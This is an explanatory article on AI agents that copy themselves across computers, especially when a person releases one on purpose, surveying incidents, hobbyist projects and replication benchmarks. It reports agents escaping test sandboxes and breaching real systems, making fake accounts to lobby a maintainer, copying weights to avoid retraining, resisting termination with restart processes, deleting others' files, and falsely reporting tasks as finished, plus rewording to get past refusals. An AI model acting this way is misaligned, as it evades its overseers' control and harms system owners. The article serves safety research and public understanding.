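# Self-replicating rogue AI agents released on purpose

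## What is a self-replicating rogue agent, and what changes when a person releases it on purpose?

A self-replicating rogue agent is an AI system that copies itself from one computer to another and keeps acting without human control. Researchers have studied the possibility since at least 2023, mostly focusing on agents that might escape from the companies that built them. A person could also release one on purpose, which would be much easier than the agent escaping on its own.

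To release a self-replicating agent, someone could rent a computer with a powerful graphics chip for a dollar or two an hour, put a free AI model on it, and tell the model to break into another machine, install a copy of itself there, and give the copy the same instruction. The person could then log off. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe a very similar test they ran for the research group Palisade Research on machines they had prepared for the purpose. The model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

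A language model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, which is called inference. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions on a computer over many steps. Ordinary software called a harness (some researchers say scaffolding) connects the model to the tools. The harness gives the model instructions, the model writes its next action, and the harness carries out that action and adds the result to the model's input before the cycle repeats.

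Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Such an API model runs only on its provider's computers. The provider can close a customer's account, but no one can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A copy here means a second working instance of the agent that can continue without the first, so weights stored on a disk but not running do not count. An agent may copy its weights, or it may copy only its instructions, memory files and harness and call a model hosted elsewhere. Programs that spread between computers without human help are called worms, and they are much older than AI agents. A conventional worm uses methods of entry written in advance, whereas an AI agent, as Air and colleagues point out, could look for weaknesses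 in systems it has not encountered before and change its approach when defenders respond.

An agent is rogue when it acts outside any person's control, however that came about. A person who launches a self-replicating agent on purpose, here called the releaser, may keep some way to command the copies. The copies are then closer to ordinary malware with an operator, and they become rogue only when the operator abandons them, loses the connection or goes to prison.

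### Where the idea came from

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was looking for early signs that a language model had become dangerous. (The team later became METR, an independent evaluation group.) Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, settled on a cluster of abilities that they named autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

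- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a model's weights had leaked or been stolen. The model then has nothing left to escape from, and the people holding the weights can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) to bring out whatever ability it has. The original definition therefore covers deliberate release, even though most of the later discussion has been about escapes.

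ARA raised concern partly because of the number of copies it could produce. Testers can roughly bound what one model will do in one place. But Kinniment and colleagues argued that once a system can multiply outside human control, testers have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time. The copies could spend what they earn on more copies, or work on improving themselves.

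In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks, most or all of which a system capable of ARA should be able to complete. The agents completed only the easiest. One, assigned to trick a consenting student into revealing a university password, researched a different person with the same name. The team concluded that the agents were far from ARA, but warned that their tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models. In a post from the same period, *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a colleague tried to define the danger threshold more concretely, but called the result a rough attempt and not an official definition. The team's conclusion about the 2023 agents is now out of date. Three years later, in the Palisade run, an agent built on a freely downloadable model did the installing by itself three times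 in a row.

Air and colleagues trace how autonomous replication lost the formal place it also once had in company policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer holds up a model's launch.

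### Three ways an agent comes loose

An agent can end up outside human control on its own initiative, by taking steps nobody asked for to get past its limits. It can also get out by accident, because people left a gap in its confinement or connected it to the wrong network, or a person can release it on purpose.

Escapes and accidents involving AI agents both made news in the summer of 2026, and they were hard to tell apart. OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to hold them, and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines this and two similar incidents and emphasises that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did. Another case came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government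 testing body. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts, based on real people, to lobby one of the project's maintainers.

The incidents Anthropic disclosed look more like accidents. After the Hugging Face breach, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had crossed the boundary of a test and compromised an outside organisation's real systems. The title of McKerchar's account for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, suggests that Claude didn't realise the systems were real. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) classifies the Hugging Face case as exploited containment and Anthropic's as misconfigured evaluation, which is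 roughly the difference between a model acting on its own initiative and an accident.

This distinction is not sharp. McKerchar sees even the Hugging Face breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and an agent that uses a gap its testers left open has both shown some initiative and benefited from someone's mistake. An agent can also show initiative without aiming to get free. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how their test was scored.

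A deliberate release is much easier to explain, because the agent spreads on a person's instructions. Air and colleagues treat this "deliberate deployment" as a separate threat from replication by agents acting on their own initiative. Some cases fall between the two. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that powerful systems built on open models by individuals and organisations outside the big laboratories are at least as dangerous as those inside, and much harder to control. Someone building such a system might give an agent a long-running job and a loose budget, intend nothing worse, and then find it renting machines for copies of itself. That would be an accident, but there would be no company security team ready to respond.

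In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) instead sorts by what the agent does, regardless of its reasons, and distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system by technical means or trickery, as human criminals and ordinary worms routinely do. Breaking out is getting out of an enclosure. The Hugging Face attack, which Sourbut uses as a running example, had elements of both. As of October 2026, Sourbut considered full escape and insider infiltration hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

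A deliberate release cuts across this scheme in a way that is easy to miss. A released open-weight agent has no need to break out, because nobody ever confined it. It needs to break in only if it spreads by hijacking machines and not by renting them. Full escape, if the phrase means an agent running on where its developer cannot reach it, is for an open-weight model close to the condition in which the releaser starts it. What Sourbut calls hypothetical is an achievement when an agent has to manage it from inside a guarded laboratory. For a person with a downloaded file, much of it comes free. (Insider infiltration, an AI system working against an organisation from a trusted place within it, has little to do with a release.)

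### Trying and succeeding

Air and colleagues split self-replication into propensity, which is whether an AI system seeks to replicate, and capability, which is whether it can succeed if it tries. Capability they divide again, into hacking a target and copying the agent onto it. For any single occasion the split amounts to a product:

chance of a new copy = chance that the agent tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

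An agent escaping on its own initiative needs both factors to be well above zero, and much of the debate about rogue AI has been about the first. The evidence is mixed. Air and colleagues collect several experiments in which models did try. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the language models they tested attempted to replicate when given access to a computer cluster and put under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition, after being trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Both results depended on situations the experimenters had set up. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability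 to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

The absence of spontaneous escape attempts is reassuring, at least for now. Air and colleagues doubt that it will last, because companies are training agents to pursue longer-term goals, and an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it stays running and has more resources. Whether that pressure will give agents a lasting drive to survive is one of the harder questions in AI safety.

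A deliberate release mostly bypasses the question of whether a model would choose to replicate. The releaser wants copies and writes that into the instructions, so the probability that the agent tries to replicate moves towards one, whatever the model would have done if left alone. For judging the danger, it is therefore much more useful to know whether models can replicate when told to than whether they ever try unprompted. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues in effect put themselves in the releaser's place. They wanted to measure ability rather than inclination, so when an agent refused a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to make a plan and let the agent continue. They did this partly to get some idea of what malicious people could do if they were able to retrain a model.

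A person who releases an agent on purpose supplies the means to run it as well as the motive. A frontier model acting on its own initiative would have to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre, or recreate them, and then find hardware able to run them. Someone releasing an open-weight model already has the weights, the harness and a paid-for machine. A company that catches its model trying to escape can shut it down and investigate, but a releaser whose agent fails can start it again, so low success rates are less reassuring.

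A model may still refuse the instruction to replicate, however. In the Palisade tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B attempted the task in 47 of 124 runs against the first target (38 percent) and refused in the rest. Nine of the 47 attempts (19 percent) produced a working copy, for an overall success rate of about 7 percent. Refusals therefore prevented more than half of the possible successes, but they are a weak barrier. Refusal rates on that target ranged from zero to 62 percent across the models tested, different wording got past many of the refusals, and fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safety training. Each copy also receives the instruction afresh and may refuse even if the original complied. The model's own inclinations therefore keep some importance after a release, particularly once the releaser has gone and nobody is there to reword the request.

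Launching an agent doesn't ensure that it survives. The launch puts it on one machine, and each further copy needs another machine, which somebody must pay for or the agent must take over from an owner who may notice. Palisade's target machines had almost no defences, and the experimenters told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main bottleneck.

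Copying by itself also does little damage beyond the stolen computer time and the cost of cleaning up. Serious harm requires other skills, which a replication test does not measure. Designing a biological weapon is very hard, and an agent that copies itself reliably may be no good at it. Blackmail takes much less skill, as does ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Kinniment and colleagues thought that even such "low-tech" threats could do significant harm if enough copies carried them out.

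## Who would release one, and has anybody done it?

People have released self-copying programs since the 1980s, and since late 2024 several people have launched AI agents meant to earn enough to cover their own running costs and to copy themselves. As of December 2026, there is no public record of a deliberately released AI agent that both kept itself running without human support and spread across real computers outside a test. Most people known to have tried something close to this were hobbyists and enthusiasts.

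### What each kind of releaser would want

Someone who releases an agent can keep a way to stop it, such as a command channel, a built-in expiry date or control over its funding. How readily they would give that up depends on what they want from the agent.

Criminals seeking profit have an obvious use for an agent that spreads by itself, but they would lose a lot by giving up control of it. They already use AI. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and fraud. The operator of a botnet (a large set of hijacked devices under common control) makes money by sending it orders, renting it out or collecting what it steals. An agent that ignores orders and spends its takings on more copies of itself earns its releaser nothing, and it may keep attracting the police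 when the releaser would rather lie low. Investigators can follow a command channel back to the operator, so a criminal might prefer an agent that needs few orders but still obeys them.

Hobbyists and artists mostly want to see what happens. The agent's independence is often the point of the project, so they may give up some control over it. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes two examples. Terminal of Truths, which the AI researcher Andy Ayrey began as performance art, ran an account on the social network X and persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin. In "Setting Your Pet Rock Free", the AI group Nous Research put an agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The agent then held its own passwords and keys. Neither project was meant to make an agent that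 spreads, but the second shows that some people will deliberately lock themselves out of an agent.

People who believe that AI should be free of human control would, on principle, release an agent without keeping a way to shut it down. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* lists "misguided ideology" among the reasons people might help agents copy themselves, along with payment and persuasion. Persuasion could matter more than it first appears, since the helper might be an ordinary user who has grown attached to an agent and doesn't want it to end.

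States generally want to keep control, because a weapon that spreads too far exposes its makers and can hit their allies. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after a set date, but it still reached computers far outside Iran. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. NotPetya's makers, whom the US and British governments identified as Russian military officers, aimed it at Ukraine in 2017, but it also disabled companies around the world, including some Russian ones. A state might still want an agent that can work for weeks inside a network cut off from the internet, where it can't receive orders. A careful state would set a time limit on that loss of contact.

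Someone who wants to cause mass harm would give up the ability to stop the agent, because the police could use the same means to stop it. But a self-replicating agent is an awkward weapon, since early copies could alert defenders before they did much damage. People who want mass harm are also rare, and those with the technical ability are rarer. Freely downloadable models reduce the skill needed, so they could give more people who already want mass harm the means to attempt it.

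A releaser can also lose control without meaning to, and the best-documented case is nearly forty years old.

### The Morris worm

At 8:30 pm on 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 22-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the early internet. He launched it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to disguise where it came from. It spread among two common kinds of machine, VAX and Sun-3 computers running the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

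Morris said he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He designed the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed, and it had no instructions to destroy or steal anything. When it reached a computer, it checked whether a copy was already running there and, if so, normally didn't install another. But Morris worried that administrators would keep the worm out by setting their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven.

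That ratio was far too high. Copies reached the same machines much more often than Morris had expected, and each round of checks left more copies behind, until the computers were too slow to use. Morris had assumed that routine restarts, which killed the worm, would limit the number of copies, but people restarted these machines only every week or two.

The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 machines. This is a rough guess, which assumes that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps a tenth of them were infected. The worm affected universities, military sites and medical research centres, among others, and dealing with it cost from $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

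When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and stop it coming back. The message arrived too late to help because the worm had clogged the network.

In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the first felony conviction under that law. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not intended to cause damage, but in March 1991 the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. He later became a professor at MIT.

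Morris did not want to lose control of the worm, but he built no way to recall it and relied on a limit he had never tested at scale. Someone who releases an AI agent could make the same mistake with less warning. Unlike the limit in Morris's worm, which was code that ran the same way every time, a limit in an agent's written instructions depends on the model following them in each new copy.

### ChaosGPT

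In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT set up an agent called ChaosGPT and posted a video of the results. Auto-GPT was a new open-source program that let OpenAI's models pursue a goal over many steps. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user described the agent as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals were to destroy humanity, achieve world domination, spread chaos and destruction, manipulate people and make itself immortal. It could browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents.

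The agent made feeble attempts at these goals. It researched nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI agents to help with the research, and posted on Twitter. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, its only effect on the world by then was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT failed mainly because its model was weak. It ran on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the GPT-4 behind the agents that did poorly in Kinniment and colleagues' tests. Researching a bomb online also leaves all the difficult parts of building one undone. And the agent used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service, so the company could have ended the project by closing one account.

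The episode is stronger evidence about motives. Auto-GPT was weeks old when somebody gave it about the worst instructions they could think of, apparently for entertainment. It is reasonable to expect someone to do the same with every capable agent the public can download.

### Agents launched to pay their own way

The projects of the next three years made more serious attempts at independence. Most involved text-only agents, which copy themselves without copying the model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that define one such agent at about 50 kilobytes, so moving them takes about a second, and the hard part is paying for the server and the model.

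Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out sealed computing hardware, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Each agent issued its own memecoin, a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention. The agent promoted the coin on X and used the proceeds to pay for its computing. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as two weeks, the agent had to destroy itself. A child received its parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted.

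This produced real copies. Hu and Rong count thirteen children over four generations (two, six, four and one). By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Automated traders had watched for each new coin and bought up the supply at launch. This ruined some of the children's prospects, and the developers had to rewrite the launch procedure so that the agents could keep reproducing.

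Hu and Rong found that several parties could stop Spore.fun's agents, which its promoters described as sovereign. These included X, which could suspend the agents' accounts, and the developers, who had a kill switch. A fixed routine in the software created each child on Phala's own machines when the coin passed the threshold, so the model never had to work out how to install itself anywhere.

**Automaton.** On 18 February 2026 Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced an open-source agent that came closer to a deliberate release. Conway Research's *automaton* describes the agent as "self-replicating" and adds "No human operator required." Each automaton had a cryptocurrency wallet and could use it to rent servers, buy web addresses and pay for inference. It could rewrite its own code, and once it earned enough it could create children with their own wallets and starting money.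 It stopped running if it couldn't pay its bills.

Wen gave his reasons in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He said that models were already intelligent enough but lacked the freedom to act without a person approving each step. He expected agents eventually to outnumber people, and he thought it was safer to build them in public than in private.

*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch. That figure doesn't separate agents that people started from agents that other agents started, so we can't tell much from it about how much copying took place. The agents as a population weren't supporting themselves. Fortune Cat, an automaton that published an account of its own experience, wrote, "The economics are brutal." Wen told his interviewer that he was loading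 server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, publicly objected the next day. In a post that ForkLog reproduces, he told Wen that it was wrong to put more distance between people and AI. He wrote that doing so would produce "slop" for now, and would raise the risk of an irreversible disaster once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous. He also pointed out that most such agents were not really sovereign, because they depended on models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

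COAI Research's *Position* examined the safeguards. Every automaton carried three written laws, which its children inherited. The first forbade harm, the second required honest work, and the third let the agent hide its reasoning from strangers. COAI Research doubted that an agent about to run out of money would obey the first two. An automaton's creator had full rights to inspect its records but no duty to step in. Even so, COAI Research thought the versions then running were probably too weak to do serious harm.

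**OpenLife.** The best-documented experiment came from artificial-life researchers in Japan. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, with no task except to keep themselves going. Each agent started with $600 and counted as dead if it ran out. OpenClaw's default instructions prohibited agents from pursuing "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking," and the team deleted that clause in late April. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but the researchers had made other changes too and couldn't isolate the cause.

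Without direction from their owners, the agents wrote essays, composed music, built websites and changed how often they woke up. One, called sami, sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. They mostly couldn't overcome the practical obstacles to independence, such as phone checks and tests designed to keep out bots, so people created accounts for them and repaired failures. None earned enough to survive, and from 9 May the team paid each of them an allowance of $15 a day.

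A more dramatic but false version of this story circulated online. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that five agents died and that sami supports itself by freelancing, though it warns that it relies on a single thread on X. All six agents were receiving the allowance, and sami's own blog contradicts the claim that it supports itself. In June, samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* put the agent's spending at about $2,370 and its earnings at $50, and stated that someone else paid for its model. The agent was still posting in August, when samiopenlife's (2026) *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* discussed a study of its first 117 days.

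Masumori and colleagues report no copies spreading and no attempts to get around the limits on the agents. The agents did design an "Escape Pod" procedure that would let an encrypted copy of one agent move elsewhere once the others agreed that its host machine was dead. The researchers monitored the agents throughout and could halt any of them. They were also wary of publishing the full code because others might misuse it. This was a fairly careful, supervised experiment in the open world, so we can infer little from the lack of bad behaviour about what a careless release would produce.

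Other agents, in smaller projects, stopped running when people lost interest. The daimon network registered 38 agents, each meant to wake every half hour and act. In *Network Post-Mortem* (thoth, 2026), an agent describing itself as the last one running wrote that the others had gone quiet as their operators stopped paying, especially after someone drained the network's shared funds in late February. *The Graveyard*, a page kept by build or die, a start-up that runs agents on prepaid deposits, lists 66 agents that ran out of money or were shut down by their users.

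At least one project, Moltbunker, also advertised a network on which such agents could host and copy themselves with no central gatekeeper. *Personality Self-Replicators* says it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that someone could build a working equivalent within about a year. Academic interest is also growing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and California, describes a cycle in which an agent earns money online, pays its running costs and rents cloud servers for new copies.

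In most of these projects, the releaser didn't have to design a way to stop the agent, because it would stop running when whoever was paying for it stopped paying. That check would not work on an agent that covered its own costs, or on one that ran its own model on stolen computing power. Spore.fun's original agent came closest to covering its costs, thanks to a burst of speculation in its coin, but it still ran on its makers' hardware, and they had a kill switch.

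### Has one spread in the wild?

None of the projects above spread onto computers without the owners' permission, and security reporting has not identified another AI agent that did so after a deliberate release. When the Palisade replication tests were published in May 2026, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quoted O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert who was not involved in them. He noted that malware has copied itself for decades, but said that as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with locally run language models.

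In October, Anthropic tested whether small models could spread across cheap Android TV boxes. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) points out that the experiments did not show a fully autonomous AI worm in the wild. Arntz's *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the researchers think small models could become capable of this within months.

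Several events from 2026 resembled a release but were not one. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a working worm that researchers built as a prototype to help defenders prepare. In an experiment recounted in Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues used prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed" to get 11 of 32 models to copy themselves. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests were accidents, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces to a misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access. A criminal who uses an AI model to help with a break-in is still directing the attack, so that is not a release either.

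A few copies of a deliberately released agent might be running on rented servers without anyone having reported them. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that a text-only agent that does no visible harm would look like any other web application that calls a language model. An agent that had spread to thousands of hijacked machines would be much harder to miss, because the machines' owners and the security companies monitoring them would have many chances to notice it.

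## Which steps of self-replication can AI agents carry out?

Nobody has reported an AI agent spreading across the internet after a deliberate release, and one possible reason is that agents couldn't carry out every step. In tests from 2025, the best models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but much less reliable at installing a working copy of an agent on a new machine and keeping it running. Models have improved a lot since then, but few newer public results cover all the steps.

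### Testing the steps separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed breakdown of self-replication, *RepliBench*, in April 2025. Its researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the failures that could have caused it. They started with the outcome, an agent that has replicated across the internet, and worked out which abilities it would need. They then split each ability into smaller ones until they reached something they could test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families across four domains.

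| Domain | Example of a task | How the models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at renting suitable machines and moving cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights off a protected server | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto compute | Install copies across several machines, each able to do the same again | Could write programs that spread, but struggled to deploy working copies |
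| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to set up agents that would keep running |

The tests took place in a sandbox, where possible with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors.

The accompanying paper, *RepliBench*, covers five leading models. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored more than 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. This doesn't mean that it succeeded in half of its attempts. The score is called pass@10, and it measures the chance that at least one attempt out of ten succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

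pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model can therefore reach 50 percent on pass@10 with only about a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt. Pass@10 is too generous if a failed attempt prevents further ones. A releaser who is still around can restart the agent. A copy working alone can also try again, unless its first attempt got its account closed or alerted the owner of the machine.

The models failed the identity check completely. They had to produce a selfie and a matching identity card for an invented person, and they often drew a crude card out of simple shapes. AISI expected later models to do much better because better image generators had come out since the tests. The failure would also matter less in a deliberate release, at least at first, because the releaser could open the first account in person. The agent would need to pass such checks only if its later copies had to open their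 own accounts.

Stealing weights matters even less here, since anyone can download an open-weight model. The other two domains are harder to avoid, because a releaser who plans to leave the agent unattended needs one that can install itself on new machines and keep running there. The 2025 models did worst on these tasks.

Some failures had little to do with ability. AISI found that models sometimes refused a task after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Someone releasing a model could remove much of that reluctance by fine-tuning it, so the scores may understate what the released model could do. But models also stopped early, or reported that they had finished a task when they had done nothing. That would be a serious weakness in an unsupervised agent, which would have no reason to retry a copy it had wrongly recorded as finished.

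### How fast the scores rose

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models' success rate on tests of self-replication abilities rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025. The tests covered 11 of the 20 RepliBench families, with ten attempts at each task. These rates don't measure how often a model told to replicate succeeds.

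The gains were also uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the top five models (which AISI didn't name) were still best at getting computing power and money, but still struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. In a shorter summary, AISI emphasised that the improvements had appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

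Those appear to be the latest public RepliBench scores, and they are now more than a year old. Related skills have advanced quickly since then. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months three months earlier. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. Hacking a system and keeping a server running are different tasks, but both require an agent to carry out a long series of actions and fix its own mistakes. The weaknesses of 2025 are therefore probably less severe now.

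A releaser who wants to copy a model's weights can only use open-weight models, which tend to be weaker. But in its trends report, AISI cited outside estimates that put them only four to eight months behind the best private models. If that gap applies to replication skills, open-weight models probably matched the summer 2025 scores by about spring 2026.

### Making a complete copy

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai instead asked agents to make a whole working copy of themselves. They built the agents from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, told each one to replicate itself on the computer where it was already running, and then left it alone. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a separate, running agent that worked like the original.

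The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts and the Llama agent in five. Neither refused. In three attempts, the Llama agent never worked out how to make a copy. In some failures, it didn't realise that the copy needed a running model, or it started a dummy program instead. One failed attempt ended when an agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

In March 2025 the group extended the test to 32 open-weight models and reported that 11 of them made at least one working copy of themselves in ten attempts (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The two best, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended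 to copy themselves more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

The researchers gave the agents a lot of help. Each agent started in a folder that held its own weights, its harness and the scripts for starting them. It also received login details for an imitation cloud service, which provided a new container (a walled-off section of a computer that behaves much like a separate machine) with a powerful graphics chip once the agent logged in correctly. The agent then had to move its files across, install any missing software, and start the model and the harness. The researchers deliberately didn't list some of the necessary software, so that the agent would have to find out what was missing. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes. At the end, a tester sent the copy a greeting to check that it replied.

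The Fudan work drew criticism over its statistics and its claim that AI had crossed a "red line". Ten attempts is a small sample. At 95 percent confidence, a model that succeeded nine times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent, and a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 30 percent. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about its main result, which is nine successful systems in some passages and 11 in others. The 2024 paper describes agents that copied themselves to avoid a shutdown, and others that told their copies to replicate in turn, but gives no success rates for either.

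Others might reasonably doubt that this is the kind of self-replication that worries people. In the main 2024 test, the copy ran on the same computer as the original, and in 2025 it ran in another container on the same physical server. The agents didn't have to get past any security system, and most of the work was routine: moving files, starting programs and reading error messages. They also didn't have to earn money or find a machine, so they fell well short of the 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

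The use of a single computer is probably the least important of these limits. In Pan and colleagues' 2024 experiment, an agent first copied itself between two machines on a local network, and the researchers then moved to a single isolated device for safety. The routine nature of the work also isn't very reassuring, because a releaser would want copying to be easy, and these models were fairly weak even at the time. The studies do show that by late 2024, copying the weights and harness to a machine that was ready to receive them was no longer a major obstacle.

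The results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and found that they couldn't complete the main replication tasks. The Fudan researchers thought the companies had failed to bring out their models' full abilities. They credited their own results to their harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead and explain what was missing before each action. A better harness can make a big difference. In its trends report, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside harnesses raised success on a set of programming problems by almost 40 percent compared with a basic one. But the companies had also set different tasks from Fudan's. In one of OpenAI's, the agent had to install a specific model and make it available in a specified way, and the graders failed agents that quietly substituted an easier model. We therefore can't tell from the two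 sets of results how much of the difference came from the harness.

Pan and colleagues also tested a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, in a few harder situations in 2025. They removed basic software from the target, blocked connections the agent needed or filled up the disk. The agent got around these problems, partly by stopping other programs and deleting existing files. On someone else's computer, this would do real damage and make the owner much more likely to investigate. In another run, the researchers told the agent to keep its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it whenever they stopped it. Some press coverage has confused this run with the 32-model test, in which the researchers told the agents only to replicate. The agent succeeded at least once in each of the harder situations, but the paper doesn't report how often.

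### Copying under threat of termination

An agent left alone for months also has to notice when its approach has stopped working and try something else. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested a version of this skill in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It put agents in charge of an online service and told them to keep it available. The service ran on Kubernetes, widely used software that manages programs across a group of computers. An automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources.

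Adding instances to the existing deployment (the group of instances that Kubernetes managed together) helped only briefly, because the process kept removing them. To succeed, the agent had to create a new deployment that the process wasn't targeting. The test had four scored stages: checking the service, deciding to act, starting at least one new instance, and escaping to a separate deployment.

Of the 21 model variants, 18 started a new instance at least once, but only seven escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning mode escaped most often, in 70 percent of runs. DeepSeek-V3 escaped in 50 percent. Qwen2.5-72B, which had copied itself reliably in the first Fudan study, started new instances in 80 percent of runs but never escaped. In one run, it responded to the falling number of instances by repeatedly adding more to the same deployment.

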